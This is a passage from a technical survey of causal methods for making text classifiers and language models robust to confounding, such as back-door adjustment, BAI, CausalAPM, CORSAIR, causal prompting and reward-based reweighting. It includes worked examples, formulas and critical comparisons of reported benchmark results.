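In an invented example of the effect, half of the training users are men, and 90% of the men but only 10% of the women live in New York. One user's words about places suggest an 80% chance that the user lives in New York. The user also writes "makeup", which women use nine times as often as men in both cities.

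| Probability of New York | With "makeup" | With a word men use nine times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| As if the user were a man | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| As if the user were a woman | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Adjusted prediction | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Once the classifier is given a gender, the word "makeup" adds no information about the city, so the adjusted prediction no longer depends on that word. That prediction is 0.64, below the 0.80 that the place words support, but the two values rise and fall together, so the adjusted prediction ranks users correctly, as Matton and colleagues' fixed-weight averages do.

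The formula would give P(y | do(x)) if the text influenced the label. Tweets don't determine where their author lives, so changing them has no effect on the label, and P(y | do(x)) is 0.50 for every text. Landeiro and Culotta write that they are "not attempting any causal interpretation". The adjustment works here because some words depend only on gender and others only on the city. This assumption differs from the back-door criterion.

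On real text, a classifier with 22,000 word features may still rely on gendered words even when gender is an input. Training penalises large weights, so Landeiro and Culotta gave the gender input a value of 10 instead of 1, so that it needed only a tenth of the weight to have the same influence. The weights of words such as "makeup" and "bestie" then moved close to zero.

They also compared the adjustment with balancing the data by subsampling. On Twitter, both methods beat ordinary logistic regression by about 20 points when the correlation between gender and city changed sharply. When the correlation stayed the same, the adjustment lowered performance by at most about 2 points. On film reviews, with horror as the confounder, subsampling did about 10 points worse than the other methods, because positive reviews of horror films were rare and subsampling discarded most of the data.

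The third task was to identify the party of Canadian members of parliament from their speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. All Liberals in the older training data were in government, so positivity failed. When the researchers added five examples from a later parliament, in which the Conservatives governed, subsampling led by 5 to 15 points, but the adjustment overtook it at 58 examples.

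Their longer paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), shows that such shifts also happen without any sampling. A classifier that identified US Congress members' party from their tweets had an F1 score of 0.785 when the link between party and the topic of health care was unchanged, and 0.64 at the largest shift. With the adjustment, the score at the largest shift was about 8 points higher.

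In the same paper, adjusting for gender raised F1 on Twitter from 0.78 to 0.82, but much of this benefit disappeared as the researchers mislabelled more users' gender. On Yelp reviews, the adjustment slightly lowered accuracy, apparently because the reviews reveal little about the reviewers' gender. When nobody has recorded the confounder, a separate classifier can predict it, and *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) presents two methods for using such predictions.

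*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used sentence embeddings instead of word counts. The task was to detect drug abuse in notes from two hospital sources. In the training data, 50% of the notes from the first source and 20% from the second were positive. When the second source had a much larger share of the positive notes in the test data, the adjustment improved the area under the precision–recall curve, which is at most 1, by 0.04 to 0.06. When the first source's share grew instead, the adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02. This loss is expected, because the shift made a note's source a more reliable shortcut for predicting its label.

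All of these results are now historical and come from logistic regression. The 2026 DeconDTN-Toolkit addresses the same problem.

### Inferring a confounder that nobody recorded

Yu and colleagues designed their method, bottom-up automatic intervention (BAI), for unknown confounders. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way to get a reference model.
2. Divide the training examples into groups on which the reference model behaves as differently as possible, once with five groups and once with two.
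3. Train a new model that has a separate classifier for each of the five groups, and penalise differences between the classifiers' weights.
4. Freeze that model, add a classifier for each of the two larger groups, and train only these.
5. Average the weights of all seven classifiers to make predictions.

Step 2 maximises

Σ_e [d loss_e(w · f(x), y) / dw]², evaluated at w = 1

where e is a group, f(x) is the reference model's output and w is a number that scales it. The derivative is zero if the model's confidence is about right for the group, and far from zero if the model is much too confident or not confident enough. Step 3 then minimises Σ_e loss_e + λ · Var(W_e), where W_e stands for the weights of group e's classifier and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

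Suppose the training set has 300 sentence pairs with high word overlap, 240 of them entailments, and the reference model gives each pair an 80% probability of entailment. If both groups have the same share of entailments, the sum is 0. If one group has 190 entailments among 200 pairs and the other has 50 among 100, the sum is 0.22. The sum reaches its maximum, 1.31, when one group contains all the entailments and the other contains all the remaining pairs. The objective allows this split because the method chooses each example's group separately, using the example's label.

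Yu and colleagues found that their two large groups differed mainly in how hard the examples were. Group membership is not a confounder, because the method computes it from the text and the label. The method also never computes the back-door sum over groups, so it does not identify the causal effect that the paper names.

The grouping still improves accuracy on HANS. BERT scored 62.4% with random groups, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and 65.6% with groups based on word overlap, the paper's example of a confounder. It scored 69.9% after one round with the automatic groups and 72.7% with the full method. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 82.3%.

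On the paraphrase test PAWS, BAI raised accuracy from 33.5% to 65.0%, but accuracy on Quora question pairs like those in the training data fell from 91.0% to 84.2%. Always answering "not a paraphrase" might score higher on PAWS than BAI did. Gao and colleagues report that ordinary BERT classifies 96.9% of the paraphrases in PAWS correctly and 9.8% of the other pairs. If Yu and colleagues' BERT performed similarly, its 33.5% accuracy implies that about 73% of the pairs are not paraphrases. Yu and colleagues also used the challenge sets to choose which version of the trained model to keep, which somewhat inflates the scores.

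Gao and colleagues' CausalAPM starts from a known bias, word overlap. It compresses BERT's representation of a sentence pair to 64 numbers. Four are trained to predict the overlap, and the other 60 are meant to carry the meaning. A small network is trained to predict the four from the 60, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The final prediction gives the overlap part a weight of only 0.15.

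This procedure doesn't compute the adjustment formula in the paper either. It also makes the meaning part independent of overlap across the whole dataset, but for an anti-causal task such as MNLI, Veitch and colleagues' theorem requires independence within each label. Even so, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 71.1%, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 31.3% on the non-paraphrases and fell from 96.9% to 79.1% on the paraphrases.

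Both methods predate 2025. More recent alternatives include those of Behnam and Wang and of Ravuru and Srivastava, both from 2026.

### Subtracting the bias at prediction time

A trained model can also reveal its bias when it sees only the uninformative part of a text. Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, train a classifier on biased data and correct its output afterwards. Their method, CORSAIR, computes

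c(x) = f(x) − α · f(nothing) − β · f(context)

where f is the model's output for each label. For f(nothing), the model sees no words, so the output reflects how common the labels were in training. For f(context), a summarisation tool picks out the main content words, about 62% of the text, and the method hides them. What remains, such as "not" and "a", should carry only the bias.

Subtraction is exact in the earlier film review example. Review A is 80% likely to be positive based on its content, but a model trained on the 1,000 biased reviews gives it 57% when it contains a negation. Only a quarter of the training reviews with a negation are positive. In log-odds, the model's prediction is 0.29 and the prediction from the negation alone is −1.10. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.39, which is a probability of 80%.

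This works in an anti-causal task if the model has learned the true probabilities and the context contains B and nothing else. The labels in this collection are balanced, so f(nothing) is zero. In general, the log-odds from content alone are

f(x) − f(context) + f(nothing)

The last term is added because the subtraction cancels the label frequencies, which both f(x) and f(context) include. With α = 0, the result is a prediction that treats all labels as equally common, and any positive α overcorrects.

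Qian and colleagues search for α and β between −2 and 2 on validation data. The validation data normally has the same biases as the training set, so the search tends to pick values that improve accuracy when those biases are present. The context may also contain words that matter, such as the "not" in "not good". A model trained on whole texts may not give sensible probabilities when most of the words are missing.

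The causal graph in the paper has an arrow from the trained model to the document, but the model doesn't influence what a reviewer writes. Identification is easy because anyone can run the model on a masked text, but it is uncertain whether the difference between its outputs equals the prediction from content alone.

Across 11 datasets, CORSAIR raised the average F1 of a small neural network from 30.1 to 35.3 and that of RoBERTa from 68.6 to 69.8. It also raised the score of a classifier trained on balanced and augmented data from 45.3 to 46.7. These were ordinary test sets, so the gains don't show that the models would still perform well if a correlation in the data changed. Qian and colleagues measure bias separately, as the average distance between a model's predictions and equal probabilities for all labels, so a model that was always right and completely certain would get the worst possible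 score.

The method is now of mainly historical interest. Matton and colleagues' averaging over edited texts, from 2026, avoids the problem of missing words.

### Using the chain of thought as a mediator

Companies often offer their language models only through a prompt, without access to weights or probabilities. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses front-door adjustment, Pearl's method for when the confounder can't be observed. It requires a mediator that carries the whole effect. For example, smoking and lung cancer might have a hidden common cause. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the hidden cause does not affect the tar directly, an analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, then combine them.

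Here X is the prompt, Y the model's answer and R its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes before answering. The hidden confounder U represents biases from pre-training. The formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(r | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | r, x′) · P(x′)

To approximate it, Zhang and colleagues sample several chains of thought, group similar ones, and use the size of each group to estimate P(r | x). For each group, they give the model a typical chain and training examples that show similar faulty reasoning and its correction, then ask for an answer several times. They weight each answer's vote by the size of its group.

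One of their examples is a laptop review whose author got a new adapter "and there was no change", but found the on/off switch obscure. The right label for the adapter is "neutral", but the complaint about the switch led the model to answer "negative". Suppose six of ten chains make this mistake and form one group, while the other four form a second. Simple voting gives "negative". If the model is asked again and answers "neutral" two times out of five for the first group and every time for the second, "neutral" scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, and the answer changes to "neutral".

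The formula requires that U has no direct effect on R. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge ignoring this effect for simplicity, but the same biased model writes the chain. The model also rereads the question when it answers, so the prompt can affect the answer without going through R. The formula's inner sum combines one chain with many other prompts, but the method keeps the original question and changes only the examples around it.

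A more basic problem is that even a perfect calculation of P(y | do(x)) would return the model's usual answers, including the biased ones. Anyone who types a prompt sets X from outside, and a given model's pre-training is the same for every prompt, so running the model on x already gives P(y | do(x)).

The procedure may still help a model reason. With Llama 3, accuracy on adversarially altered sentiment questions rose from 73.5% with simple voting to 78.7% with the procedure, but it fell from 80.6% to 79.8% on the original questions. On language inference, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on the altered questions and 0.5 on the originals. But accuracy on a set of school maths problems also rose, from 82.4% to 88.0%. Bias may contribute to the maths errors, but the worked corrections could also explain the gain.

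Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, object that the chain of thought inherits the model's bias. For questions about a document, they use sentences from the document as the mediator instead. They choose each sentence s by how much it helps a language model predict the question q:

IG(q, s) = H(q) − H(q | s)

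H(q) is the number of bits of surprise in the question's words. If a sentence lowers it from 40 to 34, the gain is 6 bits. The method splits the question into simpler ones, selects the top 7% of sentences for each, and marks them in the prompt as the main material. The model then writes five chains of thought, and a vote among their answers decides the final one.

The paper defines information gain in terms of the answer, which is unknown at this point, so the method instead measures how well a sentence predicts the question. A language model calculates this, so its biases can affect which sentences are selected. The selected sentences are part of the prompt rather than an effect of it, and the rest of the document stays in the prompt, so they don't carry the prompt's whole effect. The formal proof assumes that the mediator reduces bias, so it can't show that these sentences do.

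Miao and colleagues tested the method on four question-answering datasets. The scores are the average percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 33.3 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| Five chains and a vote | 38.9 | 48.2 | 45.5 |
| Prompt listing the model's biases (Du and colleagues) | 32.8 | 46.2 | 44.5 |
| Causal Prompting (Zhang and colleagues) | 39.1 | 47.9 | 45.4 |
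| Selected sentences (Miao and colleagues) | 40.0 | 49.8 | 47.3 |

Causal Prompting did no better than simple voting in this comparison, although its own paper reports clear gains over voting. Selecting sentences added one to two points. When Miao and colleagues replaced the information gain with random values, Qwen's average fell from 49.8 to 47.6, so the choice of sentences matters. However, pointing a model to the relevant part of a long document should help whether or not the model is biased, and none of these tests varied a bias.

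### Treating the reward model as an instrument

*Aligning as Debiasing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats the reward model used in reinforcement learning as an instrumental variable. An instrument affects the cause, influences the outcome only through that cause, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. In a linear model, the effect of the cause is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the cause.

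In their graph, the cause is the language model and the outcome is its output, with the pre-training data and the prompt as confounders. Xia and colleagues don't calculate the instrumental-variable estimate, which would require a reward model that varied. They compare the reward for the current model's output, r, with the reward for the original model's output to the same prompt, r₀:

w = |r − r₀|

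The method rescales w to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies each example's training loss by it. If three examples have differences of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. Training then concentrates on prompts where the reward has already changed a lot, for better or worse.

Here too, the causal effect is only named. An instrument is useful when nobody can set the cause directly, but developers can change a model's weights and observe its outputs. The reward model must also be free of the biases in the training data and prompts, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be. Crome is one attempt to remove such biases from reward models.

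Compared with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm it modifies, the method lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.083 to 0.049. Scores also fell on two toxicity classifiers not used in training (0.175 to 0.145 and 0.078 to 0.057). For bias in news summaries written by the language model T5, the improvement was much smaller on the held-out classifiers than on the one used as the reward. The experiments don't compare the weights with any other weighting scheme, so they support the weights but not the causal explanation of why they work. They also measure whether outputs are toxic or slanted, not whether a model relies on a feature B that predicts Y. GPT-2 and T5 are far weaker than current models, so these results are historical too.

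### Compared with changing the data

These methods avoid the rewriter's mistakes, but most of them still require someone to know or record something about the bias.

| Method | What it needs | Main extra cost | Tested with a changed correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | The confounder for every training text | Almost none | Yes |
| BAI | No named bias, but a challenge set for choosing the final model | A reference model and two rounds of training | Yes |
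| CausalAPM | Word overlap as the known bias | Small extra networks in training | Yes |
| CORSAIR | A way to separate content from context | An extra prediction for each text | No |
| Causal Prompting | Training examples with faulty and corrected reasoning | Many model calls for each question | Partly, with altered questions |
| Reward-difference weights | A reward model without the bias | An output from the original model for each prompt | No |
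| Rewriting the data | The biased feature, and often facts missing from the text | Rewriting, checking and retraining | Yes |

HANS is the test most often used for both approaches. The table shows accuracy before and after each correction. The last row is ICD, Sun and colleagues' rewriting method.

| Method | Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAI | BERT | 84.5% → 82.3% | 62.4% → 72.7% |
| BAI | RoBERTa | 87.3% → 85.3% | 69.8% → 76.7% |
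| CausalAPM | BERT | 84.3% → 84.2% | 61.1% → 71.1% |
| ICD | Llama 3.1-8B | 84.3% → 83.8% | 69.4% → 72.3% |

The larger gains from BAI and CausalAPM don't show that they work better than rewriting. Except for RoBERTa, the models they started from were weaker, and BAI used HANS to choose its final model. Llama was also trained on far fewer MNLI pairs. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of correction to one model with the same training data.

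The closest existing comparisons use simpler changes to the data. Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment performed as well as subsampling on Twitter data and better on film reviews, where subsampling discarded too much data. Matton and colleagues compared averaging with retraining on balanced data and found mixed results. Qian and colleagues combined the two approaches by applying CORSAIR to a classifier trained on balanced data, but this added only 1.3 points.
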